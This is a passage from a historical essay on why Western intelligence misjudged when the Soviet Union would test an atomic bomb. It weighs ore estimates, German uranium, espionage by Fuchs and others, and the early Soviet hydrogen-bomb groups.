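The analysts had evidence that the Soviet program was larger than their ore figures allowed. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told the Americans in Berlin that a Bitterfeld plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Calcium can turn uranium compounds into the pure metal used as reactor fuel. The German wartime project had made its uranium metal this way, and Nikolaus Riehl, whose team had done the work, was now making uranium for the Soviets. By mid-January 1947 other informants had confirmed the story and said the Soviets wanted even more calcium, 30 tons a month, distilled to remove impurities.

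Lowenhaupt and his colleagues looked hard for a non-nuclear use for the distilled calcium. American companies made only three to five tons of calcium a year for customers outside the atomic program. During the war, Bitterfeld had sold about five tons a month of less pure calcium to makers of radio tubes, and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. None of these customers needed distilled calcium, but reactor builders did, because traces of elements such as boron can pass from the calcium into the uranium, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

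In July 1947 a source with access to the firm's records supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. Riehl worked there, and the analysts already had a report of uranium ore going to the same place. Later that year an American laboratory tested samples of the calcium and found it pure enough for reactor fuel by American standards.

The quantities of calcium did not fit the ore estimate. Engineers at Bitterfeld had also designed calcium works for the Soviets to build at home, which could supply enough calcium to make 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At 60 tons a month, the Soviets would in less than four years have used up all the uranium in the analysts' estimate. In their June 1947 report, the analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, about the size of two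 Hanford reactors. They wrote that Soviet ore could not support such a project and concluded that the program was going badly.

Two years later, the estimates were still inconsistent. By mid-1949, the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. From the ore, they estimated a probable 850 tons and a maximum of 1,320. They settled on two possibilities, a single Hanford-type reactor or a different kind of reactor.

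The analysts had a reasonable argument for relying on ore estimates. Calcium orders showed what the Soviets were planning, but the supply of ore limited what they could make, since a government can order more calcium than it has uranium to use it on. Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, also preferred hard data to reports from secret informants. But the geological data were much less reliable than they looked. Before the war, uranium had so few uses that hardly anyone prospected for it, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits that the analysts did not know existed. Lowenhaupt blamed "hubris". A month after the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained that the agency had based its estimates of Soviet ore entirely on prewar geology.

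In February 1947 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld new, more realistic limits on impurities in the calcium they had ordered. Lowenhaupt later realized that they could do this because their first reactor had started at Christmas 1946. At the time, he and his colleagues thought the Soviets had taken their measurements on a small mock-up, and they put the reactor's start in mid- or late 1947. Their earliest date for the bomb depended on that guess about the reactor.

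They missed another clue in the purity of the calcium. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons down, usually graphite or heavy water, and a graphite reactor tolerates fewer impurities in its fuel. The Soviet limits on impurities in the calcium were strict enough for a graphite reactor, but the CIA had far more evidence about heavy water. A State Department note accompanying the estimate of 1 July 1949 cited "definite proof" of a large heavy-water program but not even low-grade rumors of suitable graphite. If the Soviets used only heavy water, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that the project would use graphite because it was quicker.

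Some intelligence officers trusted the calcium evidence enough to plan sabotage. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who ran British atomic intelligence, and an American colleague planned to contaminate the calcium with a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well, which would have ruined the uranium. The Americans supplied the boron, but the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year and Welsh's agent refused to take the risk. The first Soviet test then made the plan pointless. Throughout this period, the official estimates still gave more weight to the ore figures than to the calcium evidence.

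If the analysts had believed the calcium evidence, they would have expected more bombs, though not necessarily an earlier first one. The CIA learned in 1956 that the first production reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts. Later reactors brought the total to perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts by the middle of the decade, so the analysts' guess of 500 megawatts, based on the calcium, was sensible for the longer term.

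### Secret knowledge and later dates

Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to guess later dates, and that the earlier guesses were closer to the truth. Groves knew more than anyone about the American program and gave the longest estimates. He knew that he controlled nearly all the world's known uranium, which most outside forecasters could not take into account. He also knew more than other forecasters about Soviet spying, but seems not to have considered it.

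The pattern rests on a handful of people, and their access to secrets is hard to separate from their professions. Groves was a builder and thought the industrial plant was the real secret of the bomb. Bethe had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos and knew many secrets, yet he and Seitz expected a Soviet bomb in about 1951. The forecasts may have depended more on knowing how hard it had been for the Americans to build the factories than on knowing secrets in general.

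The physicists' more accurate forecasts did not come from a better understanding of the Soviet project. Gordin argues that the obstacles Groves named, such as the uranium shortage and the ruined economy, did slow the Soviets more than anything else. Groves failed to foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would push the country to overcome them. Institutional interests also affected the forecasts. The Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, favored early dates, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favored late ones.

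Gordin also found that forecasters seldom said which milestone they meant, which makes some of the forecasts hard to interpret. In December 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote that Russia could "work out this atom science in perhaps two years". Four months later he wrote that the secret would probably last no more than five years. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant the science the first time and the bomb the second. The two dates the CIA gave in 1948, mid-1950 and mid-1953, fit the habit of repeating "five years". The first was five years after the first American bombs, and the second was five years after the estimate.

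A few forecasters were more careful and gave separate dates for the first bomb and for a stockpile. The CIA's first estimate, in October 1946, gave 1950 to 1953 for the bomb and 1956 for a stockpile. A newspaper report of August 1949, *Russia Cannot Make Atomic Bombs Until 1952, Is Claim*, quoted the New York Times's science correspondent as allowing at least seven years from August 1945 for a first test and five more for building up stocks. The test came four weeks after the report, so the forecast was wrong, but its error can be measured because it specified a first test.

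### Why the gap does not measure espionage

The CIA's director and the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy disagreed even about how far off the agency's forecast had been. In October 1949 the director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told the committee that the agency had been off by only "a few months", counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in its estimate. The chairman responded by reading out the most probable date, mid-1953. CIA analysts had repeated that date on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test (Burr 2009).

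Other forecasts give absurd results if the gap between the predicted and actual test dates is taken as the time espionage saved. Groves's Senate testimony would mean that spies saved the project 11 to 16 years, and the British committee's estimate would mean that they saved about 16 months. Stalin's deadline of January 1948 would mean that they delayed it by 20 months. The forecast by Bethe and Seitz gives a saving of about two years, close to what several witnesses said, but the two physicists made no allowance for spies, and some other error in their forecast could explain the gap.

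The CIA's analysts were wrong about a good deal else:

- They dated the first Soviet reactor at least six months too late.
- They underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could mine.
- They expected export controls to hold the program back for longer than they did.
- They gave too much weight to heavy water and missed the choice of graphite.
- They thought that the shortage of ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from German scientists such as Riehl.
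- They made no allowance for published information, including the Smyth Report, or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.
- They did not foresee how much Stalin would make the rest of the country give up for the bomb.

The forecasts also left out espionage. Nobody can find its share of the error by estimating the other errors and subtracting them, because the effects depended on one another. For instance, Riehl's skill at making uranium metal mattered more once there was plenty of ore.

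Correcting just one of these errors can remove the gap. With the right date for the first reactor, the CIA's own method for finding the earliest possible date gives August 1949, the month of the test. Concluding from this that spying saved no time would be as unjustified as concluding that it saved four years. Intelligence had influenced Kurchatov's choices before the reactor ran, and may have made up for shortages afterwards.

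### What the forecasters thought would hold the Soviets up

Forecasts are better evidence about constraints than about dates, because they show what informed people expected to delay the Soviet project before anyone knew the result. Most of those who gave reasons named physical and industrial shortages. The British committee based its forecast mainly on uranium supply, and Groves's businessmen worried about skilled workers and precision equipment. The CIA's analysts went further and judged that the lack of good ore cancelled out any advantage from espionage, which implies that stolen information could save little or no time.

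The forecasters could have been right that ore supply would limit the Soviet program and still have misjudged how much ore there was. Gordin's view that shortages slowed the Soviets most partly supports them. But if the ore arrived sooner than they expected, stolen drawings could have saved months that the forecasts left out.

Rafferty was an exception because he expected missing knowledge to delay the Soviets by years. He thought they would need five years just to develop the barrier, the extremely fine screen that separates uranium isotopes in a gaseous diffusion plant. If he was right, keeping the barrier secret could have delayed an enriched-uranium bomb, but it would not have delayed the plutonium bomb that the Soviets tested first.

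## Reconstructing the Soviet project from its records

Forecasters in the 1940s had to guess how much uranium the Soviets had, but historians no longer have to. According to Chernyshev, Russia's atomic ministry published twelve books of documents on the bomb project between 1998 and 2010, and veterans have written about its mines and plants. With a date and a quantity for each step, a historian can find the critical path to the first test and estimate how much later the test would have come without a particular piece of help.

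### The ore

*Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that in the spring of 1945 the Soviet secret police, who by then ran the uranium mines, counted 430 tons of ore on hand. Nearly all of that was rock. Ore at one early Central Asian mine contained between 0.14 and 4.52 percent uranium oxide, and at those grades 430 tons would hold between roughly half a ton and 19 tons of oxide. That range includes Kurchatov's own figure of seven tons of uranium oxide at his laboratory in May 1945, reported in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). The first Soviet reactor would need about 45 tons of uranium and the first production reactor 150.

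The Combined Development Trust, which Britain and the United States had set up in 1944, was meant to keep things that way. Both Gordin and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) give its share of the world's known uranium as 97 percent, but the original figure covered only the output of countries already producing uranium. Groves (1945) gave that figure for the Trust's countries in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a letter of 3 December to the Secretary of War, and gave lower shares for undeveloped deposits. The British Empire held 60 percent of the large, poorer deposits that companies could soon mine at a profit, and Sweden held the rest. The Trust's countries held only 35 percent of the very poor deposits, which someone might develop if cost did not matter, and Russia and Argentina held the other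 65 percent.

Groves added that complete control was impossible, and that the Soviets could probably not use their own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", as Stalin went on to do. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, describes donkeys carrying ore down mountain paths in the Pamirs in 1944 and 1945, when the Central Asian mines had only 565 workers. By the beginning of 1950 they had more than 18,000. In 1947 these mines and their mills processed 176,600 tons of ore to get 66 tons of uranium, or nearly 2,700 tons of ore for each ton of metal. Mellor writes that the secret police put prison laborers into mines where ordinary workers had been before. Wellerstein (2012), in *Rare Photos of the Soviet Bomb Project*, points out that ore too poor for the United States to mine economically was good enough for a government using slave labor.

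Most of the uranium, however, came from Eastern Europe. Shamberg gives these yearly amounts, in tons of uranium contained in ore or concentrate:

| Year | Central Asia | Eastern Europe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | no figure | 60 | at least 60 |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 275 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 583 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 1,179 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 1,881 |

By the end of 1948 the mines had yielded about 918 tons, more than the CIA thought the Soviets probably had the following summer. The richest source was the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany, but Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviets only discovered how much ore it held in 1946. Kurchatov wanted to run a reactor that year, so he needed uranium that others had already mined.

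### The uranium from Neustadt

Kurchatov got his uranium from Germany. In May 1945 Soviet search teams followed the army into Berlin looking for German atomic scientists, equipment and uranium. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists went, when Kurchatov's whole laboratory employed fewer than 100 people. Oleynikov infers that work in Moscow must have nearly stopped for two months. The project's leaders evidently thought the search was worth interrupting their research.

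Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, came across the records of a company that had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. Military counterintelligence interrogated a manager, who said the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. There were ten Neustadts in the Soviet zone, and in the last one they tried, Neustadt am Glewe, the physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a leather tannery. Another team had found nearly as much at a bombed factory north of Berlin. Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the searchers had brought home 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds in all.

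Historians often repeat that this uranium saved the Soviets a year, but the claim has changed in retelling. Holloway heard it from Khariton, who had heard it from Kurchatov. In his interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway said that the Neustadt uranium had saved a year "in building their first reactor, an experimental reactor". Oleynikov, also relying on Khariton, writes that the uranium found in Germany saved the whole atomic project a year. His version counts all the uranium found in Germany instead of one town's, and applies the year to the bomb instead of a small reactor. Kurchatov gave no length of time in his own 1946 report, where he wrote that the German uranium had "substantially changed the situation" for the reactor and for the project's other uranium installations.

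Judging by the tonnages, a year seems about right for the first reactor, F-1, which started on 25 December 1946 with 45 tons of uranium. The East European mines delivered 60 tons in 1946, but the plant at Elektrostal, which made the reactor's fuel, did not open its workshop for rich imported ore until the first half of 1947. Without the German oxide, Kurchatov could hardly have filled F-1 before the second half of 1947.

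Losing the German uranium might have delayed the bomb less. The two reactors together needed about 195 tons, and the mines had yielded at least 335 by the end of 1947. If the plants could turn ore into fuel within six months, the mines alone could have supplied the production reactor by June 1948, when it actually started. The bomb would then have been delayed only to the extent that the engineers had to wait for results from F-1. They began designing the production reactor in March 1946, nine months before F-1 ran, but Shamberg writes that the experiments on F-1 determined the production reactor's dimensions and operating characteristics. The German uranium may therefore have brought the bomb forward by anything from a few months to a full year, depending on how much of the design work the engineers could have done from theory alone.

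### From the first reactor to the test

The main dates on the plutonium branch, most of them from Shamberg, divide the four years between Stalin's crash order and the first test as follows:

| Date | Step | Months since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin orders the crash program | |
| 25 December 1946 | F-1, the experimental reactor, starts | 16 |
| 22 June 1948 | The production reactor reaches its design power | 18 |
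| February 1949 | The chemical plant delivers its first plutonium | 8 |
| Early August 1949 | The metal plant finishes the plutonium parts | 5 |
| 29 August 1949 | First test | less than 1 |

Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that technical problems forced the Soviets to close their first plutonium reactor for a year, but that doesn't fit these dates. Shamberg, following A. K. Kruglov's history of the Soviet nuclear industry, writes that the engineers shut it down for major repairs in January 1949 and restarted it at the end of March. The other dates support Kruglov. The test came only fourteen months after the reactor first reached full power, so a year's stop would have left about two months to make all the plutonium. Holloway was speaking from memory and may have meant the whole troubled period, since breakdowns had already stopped the reactor several times before January.

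The difference matters for estimates of delay. Someone who believed the shutdown lasted a year might conclude that a warning about the fault would have brought the bomb forward by most of a year. If the shutdown lasted two or three months, the warning could have saved no more than that, and possibly less, since the chemists could go on extracting plutonium from fuel that had already been in the reactor. They delivered their first product in February, while the reactor was idle.

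The last two rows of the table are the best evidence of what set the date of the test. The test followed within four weeks of the plutonium parts being finished, whereas the parts would have had to wait longer if the designers had been running late. Plutonium was therefore probably the last thing the project was waiting for, and the design branch had some slack. It is hard to tell how much, because people who know that a part will not arrive for months have little reason to finish everything else early, and Khariton's team used some of its time to repeat the American calculations.

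Wellerstein calls the acquisition of raw uranium "the key setter of the timetable", and people at the time thought so too. Boris Chirkov, who ran the Central Asian mines, recalled Stalin telling him that Kurchatov considered a bomb realistic within about five years if he could get uranium. As a mine director, Chirkov may have had reason to exaggerate uranium's importance, but his account agrees with everything else known about the summer of 1945.

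It is less clear that a shortage of ore was still holding up the project a year later. Oleynikov calculates that the German uranium was enough to fill both F-1 and the production reactor, and Shamberg writes that it reached the Soviet Union at the end of 1945. F-1 still took another year. During that year, staff at the Elektrostal plant had to learn to make very pure uranium metal in quantity, which they managed between June and November 1946. The next eighteen months went into building and equipping a reactor complex in the Urals, with about 45,000 people on the construction site, and more ore in 1946 would not have sped up that work.

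If that is right, the Trust's purchases delayed a Soviet arsenal more than the first Soviet test. One reactor was enough for one bomb, but a stockpile needed several, each with its own load of uranium. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, by Chernyshev's figures, and American reactors had produced about 950.

Luck also played a part. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area of Germany that was about to come under Soviet control. If they had also found the barrels in the tannery and the stock north of Berlin, the same policy of denial could also have delayed the first Soviet test by up to a year.

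### The step each secret could shorten

Once the steps are in order, each leak can be set against the step it could have helped:

| What the Soviets learned | Step it could shorten | Could it have moved the 1949 test? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain thought a bomb feasible (1941) | The decision to start | Only if Moscow acted on it |
| The Americans had a working reactor (1943) | Choosing how to make the bomb's material | Yes, through the supply of plutonium |
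| A by-product of fission could stall a reactor | Getting the production reactor to run steadily | Yes, if the engineers would otherwise have been caught out |
| How the American enrichment plant worked | Enriching uranium | No, because the first bomb used plutonium |
| How plutonium behaves (from late 1944) | Choosing a type of bomb | Yes, if the design would otherwise have been ready after the plutonium |
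| A description of the American plutonium bomb (1945) | Working out the design | Yes, on the same condition |

Dates can put limits on how much time a leak saved, as they do for Fuchs's information about plutonium's behavior. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that this information was entirely new to the Soviets, because they had no plutonium to measure. It also ruled out the simplest type of bomb. Shamberg writes that a Moscow cyclotron that started in September 1944 made the project's first micrograms of plutonium, and that by 1947 a Moscow institute had an installation for extracting the first milligrams from reactor fuel. Without Fuchs, the designers might have discovered the problem in about 1947. They would then have had about two years to find another design before the plutonium was ready in August 1949. The leak saved no time on the first test if two years would have been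 enough, and about two years if they would have needed four.

The information about enrichment may even have led the Soviets to choose a harder method. In 1940 some of their physicists favored centrifuges for separating uranium isotopes. According to Oleynikov, after Kurchatov reviewed the intelligence in 1942, the project turned to gaseous diffusion because it worked in the United States. The first Soviet diffusion plant opened in 1948 and at first produced nothing. Engineers replaced nearly 5,000 leaking compressors, and even then the plant could not reach the intended level of enrichment by itself. Centrifuges eventually proved better, but the first prototype centrifuge plant opened only in 1957, so diffusion was probably still the quicker choice. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, after their first test, so that test did not depend on any time the leak saved or lost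 in enrichment.

### Hiroshima, prisoners and German engineers

Other things sped up the project in the same years, and it is easy to credit their effects to the spies.

The British report of 1941 is the clearest case of a leak that had no effect for a long time. Stalin did not order uranium research to resume until eleven months after it arrived, and his reasons were mixed. Holloway mentions separate information about German work on a bomb, which, according to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, made Stalin think seriously about starting again. Wellerstein gives more credit to Georgy Flerov, a young physicist who searched the scientific journals in 1942 and noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that the United States was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If his letters mattered, American secrecy helped to start the Soviet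 project, because the sudden lack of publications revealed what the physicists were doing.

The lost eleven months probably made little difference to the Soviet project. Chernyshev argued that an earlier decision would hardly have helped because the country lacked uranium, and the table of ore seems to support him. According to Mellor, the search that followed the order found no new deposits in 1943 or 1944, though Shamberg describes the prospecting in those years as very limited. The richest ore the project used was in Germany, where the Soviets could not get it until the war ended.

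Hiroshima affected the Soviet project much more than the British report did. In May 1945, when Soviet leaders already had detailed reports on the American project, Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Three months later, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The bombing had shown everyone that an atomic bomb worked and what it could do to a city, which perfect secrecy inside the American laboratories would not have hidden. An estimate of how long such secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb should therefore still include the effect of Hiroshima, unless it is for a case in which the Americans never used the bomb.

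The atomic bombings of Japan also made the stolen documents more useful. Before August 1945, the drawings described a device that might fail. Khariton's team copied it because the same design had since destroyed Nagasaki. Some of the time that Fuchs is credited with saving therefore depended on the bombings, which were independent of his spying. Without the drawings, the designers would have learned from the bombings only that a working design existed.

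Prison labor sped up the other branch of the project, plutonium production. Most of the 45,000 people who built the plutonium complex in 1947 and 1948 were prisoners, and Shamberg notes that Beria could draw on the camps for the project's most difficult and dangerous jobs. This labor had nothing to do with secrecy, but it made a stolen design more useful, because faster construction left the designers less time before the plutonium arrived.

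German specialists also worked mainly on materials. About 200 came to the Soviet Union, some willingly, and by the end of 1948 there were about 300, including skilled workers. The Soviets kept them away from the design of the bomb. The most important for the first test was Nikolaus Riehl, whose small team at Elektrostal helped turn the uranium into metal. According to Oleynikov, Riehl read about a better way of purifying uranium in a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, and his colleagues had it ready to run by June 1946. A second improvement came from a Soviet scientist who would not tell Riehl where he got the idea. Riehl assumed it came from spies, but others say a Soviet institute had tried the method in 1944.

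In about a year, one plant used German expertise, equipment stripped from German factories, a published American report and possibly a stolen secret. Soviet writers often point out that their country worked out how to make uranium metal in six months, while the United States took 23. No one knows how much of that difference came from any one of these sources.

Oleynikov concludes that German resources saved the Soviet Union "up to five years", which seems too high for the first test. He thinks that without German help the Soviets would have needed about ten years, the figure he attributes to American intelligence, but the American estimates were based on mistaken beliefs about Soviet ore. Much of the German scientists' best work was on enrichment, which did not contribute to the 1949 bomb. The mines were producing plenty of uranium by 1948, so the German stock cannot account for five years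 either. Oleynikov's broader point is sound: histories that debate the roles of spies and physicists tend to overlook the German uranium.

### Testing Holloway's estimate

Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that espionage saved them between about 16 and 40 months. The Carnegie Quarterly article that gives these dates also describes his view more loosely, as a saving of "months or even years". He published his history before most of the Soviet documents came out, and has since said that they would change some things in the book but not the fundamental story.

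One way to test the estimate is to take away the spies and rebuild both branches.

The weapons bureau, which handled design, opened in April 1946. If its designers had started from nothing and finished in 1951, they would have taken about five years. They tested a bomb of their own design in 1951, which fits that estimate, but without the copy of the American bomb they might have finished it earlier or later.

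On the materials branch, suppose that without intelligence Kurchatov had hesitated between reactors and enrichment, and that the first production reactor had started two years late, in June 1950. By then the mines were delivering more than 1,800 tons of uranium a year, so there would have been enough fuel. The real project took fourteen months to get from the reactor to the test, and at that pace the plutonium would have been ready by August 1951. Holloway's dates therefore allow for a delay of two years or more in the supply of plutonium, provided the designers were working at the same time.

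The uranium bomb puts a rough upper limit on how late the first Soviet bomb would have come. It could have used a simpler design, and Holloway says the Soviets would have built one first if they had had the enriched uranium, which they got in 1951. If the plutonium bomb had run into serious trouble, a uranium bomb might have been ready before it, in 1951 or 1952. This limit is uncertain because the enrichment plant also drew on stolen plans and might have come later without them.

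A date much after 1952 would require delays on both routes. A date before 1951 is harder to rule out, because the designers would have had a working reactor, official confirmation that a bomb was possible and Stalin's full attention. A cruder device of their own might have been ready in 1950. Holloway's range looks reasonable, though its early end is more doubtful than its late one.

### Dividing the credit between secrecy and ore

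Even complete records would not allow a historian to say how much of the Soviet delay was due to secrecy alone. A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that designing a bomb takes three years if the secrets leak and five if they do not. Producing the material takes four years if ore is scarce and three if it is ample. As before, the longer branch sets the date:

| Illustrative figures | Secrets leak (design: 3 years) | Secrets hold (design: 5 years) |
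|---|---|---|
| **Ample ore (material: 3 years)** | 3 years | 5 years |
| **Scarce ore (material: 4 years)** | 4 years | 5 years |

Perfect secrecy delays the rival two years longer than secrecy that leaks if ore is ample, and one year longer if ore is scarce. Denying the rival ore adds a year of delay if the secrets leak but none if they are kept, because the rival is then waiting for its designers anyway.

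Suppose a government wants to know how long secrecy and ore denial together delayed a rival's project. The project would take three years with ample ore and leaking secrets, and five with scarce ore and perfect secrecy, so the joint effect is two years. Starting from the three-year case, secrecy alone adds two years and ore denial alone adds one, which makes three. Starting from the five-year case, letting the secrets leak shortens the project by one year and releasing the ore doesn't shorten it at all, which makes only one.

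One could make the figures add up by introducing the policies one at a time. If secrecy comes first, it gets credit for two years and ore denial for none. If ore denial comes first, each gets credit for one year. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each policy's credit over all possible orders, which gives secrecy a year and a half and ore denial half a year. This may be a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't describe any history in which secrecy delays the rival by a year and a half.

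Adding up Soviet estimates of the time saved can also overstate the combined effect. Khariton said that the stolen plans saved two or three years, and Kurchatov reportedly said that the German uranium saved one. Added together, these figures suggest that without either the Soviets would have tested a bomb in 1952 or 1953. But the plans helped mainly with design, and the uranium helped with material. Without either, much of the extra year spent waiting for uranium could have passed while the designers were still at work.

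The example also assumes that leaks help only the designers, and in the Soviet case that is too simple. Intelligence influenced the choice of plutonium, warned of a reactor problem, and may have improved the making of uranium metal. Suppose, then, that without leaks the material branch takes two years longer as well, so five years with ample ore and six with scarce ore:

| Illustrative figures | Secrets leak | Secrets hold |
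|---|---|---|
| **Ample ore** | 3 years | 5 years |
| **Scarce ore** | 4 years | 6 years |

Perfect secrecy now delays the project by two years whether or not ore is scarce, and ore denial always delays it by one. The separate delays add up to the joint delay of three years, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the leaks had saved one year on materials instead of two, the results would match the first table, because the five years of design would still hide the difference.

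The value of the Soviet spies depends heavily on how much they helped with the reactors and the fuel, the part of their work that the witnesses discussed least. If they helped only with the bomb drawings, the shortage of plutonium cancelled some of the time they saved. But if they kept Kurchatov from spending a year or two on the wrong kind of plant, they brought the first bomb forward by that much, because plutonium production determined the date.

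## Comparisons between programs and between teams

Archives can show which step a leak might have shortened, but not how long the people who received it would have taken without it. Researchers can also compare them with builders who lacked the secret. The Soviet Union nearly ran this comparison by accident when it assigned two groups of physicists to the hydrogen bomb and showed Fuchs's papers to the leader of only one.

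### The two Soviet hydrogen-bomb groups

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start nuclear fusion in deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. On 13 March 1948 Fuchs, by then back in Britain, gave a Soviet officer in London a detailed description of the hydrogen bomb the Americans had been considering in 1946. In this design, later called the classical Super, a fission bomb would ignite deuterium and tritium at one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, and the fusion would spread along it.

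Goncharov reports in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that Yakov Zeldovich, who had led a small group on the problem since 1946, received permission to read the papers, but his colleagues in Moscow did not. In June 1948 the government told another physicist, Igor Tamm, to form a second group. Its members, who soon included Andrei Sakharov and Vitaly Ginzburg, had no access to the papers.

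| | Zeldovich's group | Tamm's group |
|---|---|---|
| Began work | June 1946 | June 1948 |
| Saw Fuchs's 1948 papers | Zeldovich only | Nobody |
| Main design | The "Tube", a Soviet classical Super | The "Layer Cake", alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel |
| Progress | Reported calculations in November 1947 and was still studying the design in 1949 | Had the idea by October 1948, a first report in January 1949 and a better fuel by March 1949 |
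| Outcome | Never became a bomb | Exploded in August 1953 with a yield of 400 kilotons |

The group without the secret did much better, and American experience suggests why. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and colleagues at Los Alamos calculated that the classical Super would need enormous amounts of tritium to ignite, and that the burning would probably not spread even then. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead. In a secret history written in 1952 and quoted in *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990), Hans Bethe concluded that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". Bethe thought the Soviets would have wasted a great deal of effort if they had followed Fuchs's information.

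If so, this piece of espionage slowed the Soviet program. Edward Teller, who had championed the classical Super, argued that the step from the 1946 ideas to a working bomb was shorter than Bethe claimed, and that Fuchs had worked on some of the ideas that later proved crucial. Both men had a stake in the answer. Bethe's version supported Oppenheimer's opposition to a crash program in 1949, and Teller's version implied that the opposition had wasted an American lead.

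Comparing the two groups also doesn't isolate the effect of the papers Fuchs delivered in 1948. Zeldovich's group was already working on the Tube before then, partly because of intelligence from 1945, so the papers can't have caused the wrong choice by themselves. Zeldovich had also moved to KB-11, which was busy with the atomic bomb. Tamm's group started from the Tube too, since its official task was to check Zeldovich's calculations. Sakharov thought of the Layer Cake while checking them.

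The separation did not last either. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see the secret figures for how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. Beria's officials refused to show the documents to "extra" people but agreed to send the figures without naming their source. Tamm received them on 27 April. An American journal had printed similar figures in its issue of 15 April, so by then the leak saved Tamm's group only about the time the journal would have taken to reach Moscow. Fuchs's papers had contained the figures since March 1948. Soviet secrecy therefore delayed the group's access to them longer than American secrecy did, since Beria could have let Tamm use them when the group began work that June, ten months before he received them.

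Those ten months may not have delayed the bomb. Ginzburg had already proposed lithium deuteride, a solid fuel, without knowing the figures. When he reworked his estimates with the figures in August 1949, the case for the fuel became much stronger, but Beria made no new decisions on the hydrogen bomb until the following year.

The technical content of Fuchs's papers was misleading, but their news that the Americans were working on a hydrogen bomb led the Soviet government to recruit the people who found a better design. Stalin, Molotov and Beria received a translation on 20 April 1948, and Goncharov writes that they took it as evidence of a possible major American advance. Decrees in June ordered the Physics Institute to set up Tamm's group within 48 hours and provided for Sakharov to have a room of his own.

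A public statement could have the same effect. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb in June 1949, and Beria did nothing. President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would continue its own work. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, the committee in charge of the Soviet project met within four days, and the government adopted a resolution on 26 February.

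### Whether fallout revealed the later design

It was hard to raise the Layer Cake's yield much above a megaton. The bomb that replaced it has two stages. Radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel, which burns far better when compressed. Teller and Ulam proposed this design in the United States in early 1951. The Americans tested it on 1 November 1952 in a shot called Mike, which yielded more than ten megatons. The Soviets tested their own two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955.

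Hirsch and Mathews argued that the United States may have revealed the design by testing it. In highly compressed fuel, the neutrons released by fusion are unusually close together, so nearby uranium nuclei absorb many of them in quick succession. This produces very heavy isotopes and elements, which chemists can find in the fallout. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris from the Mike test. Bethe, who had chaired the American committee that analyzed fallout from the Soviet test of August 1953, told Hirsch and Mathews that good scientists could have inferred the compression from Mike's debris. He called this the "key to the whole business" and agreed that the Soviets would have needed about three years to act on it.

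Bethe knew as well as anyone what fallout could reveal, but he was describing what the Soviets could have done, and Hirsch and Mathews wrote that nobody knew whether the Soviets had done it. Other Los Alamos veterans were less convinced. Carson Mark, who took over from Bethe, doubted that the Soviets could have worked out Mike's construction from its debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. Teller thought Sakharov clever enough to have invented the bomb alone.

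The three-year interval is weak evidence, because the Soviets did not need three years to build the bomb once they had the idea. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) identifies a January 1954 memo by Zeldovich and Sakharov as the first Soviet record of the design. The Soviets tested the bomb 22 months later. The Americans had taken about 20 months from Teller and Ulam's joint report to the Mike test.

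Sakharov had also thought of compression almost four years before Mike. In his first report on the Layer Cake, in January 1949, he mentioned using an extra plutonium charge to compress it. From Mike's debris he could have learned that strong compression worked, which would have been valuable encouragement, but he would have learned much less about how to achieve it, which was what he was missing. The sketch in the 1954 memo shows an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy box and what looks like a Layer Cake at the other. Wellerstein and Geist think the design grew out of the Layer Cake, because the designers knew that ordinary explosives could not compress it enough.

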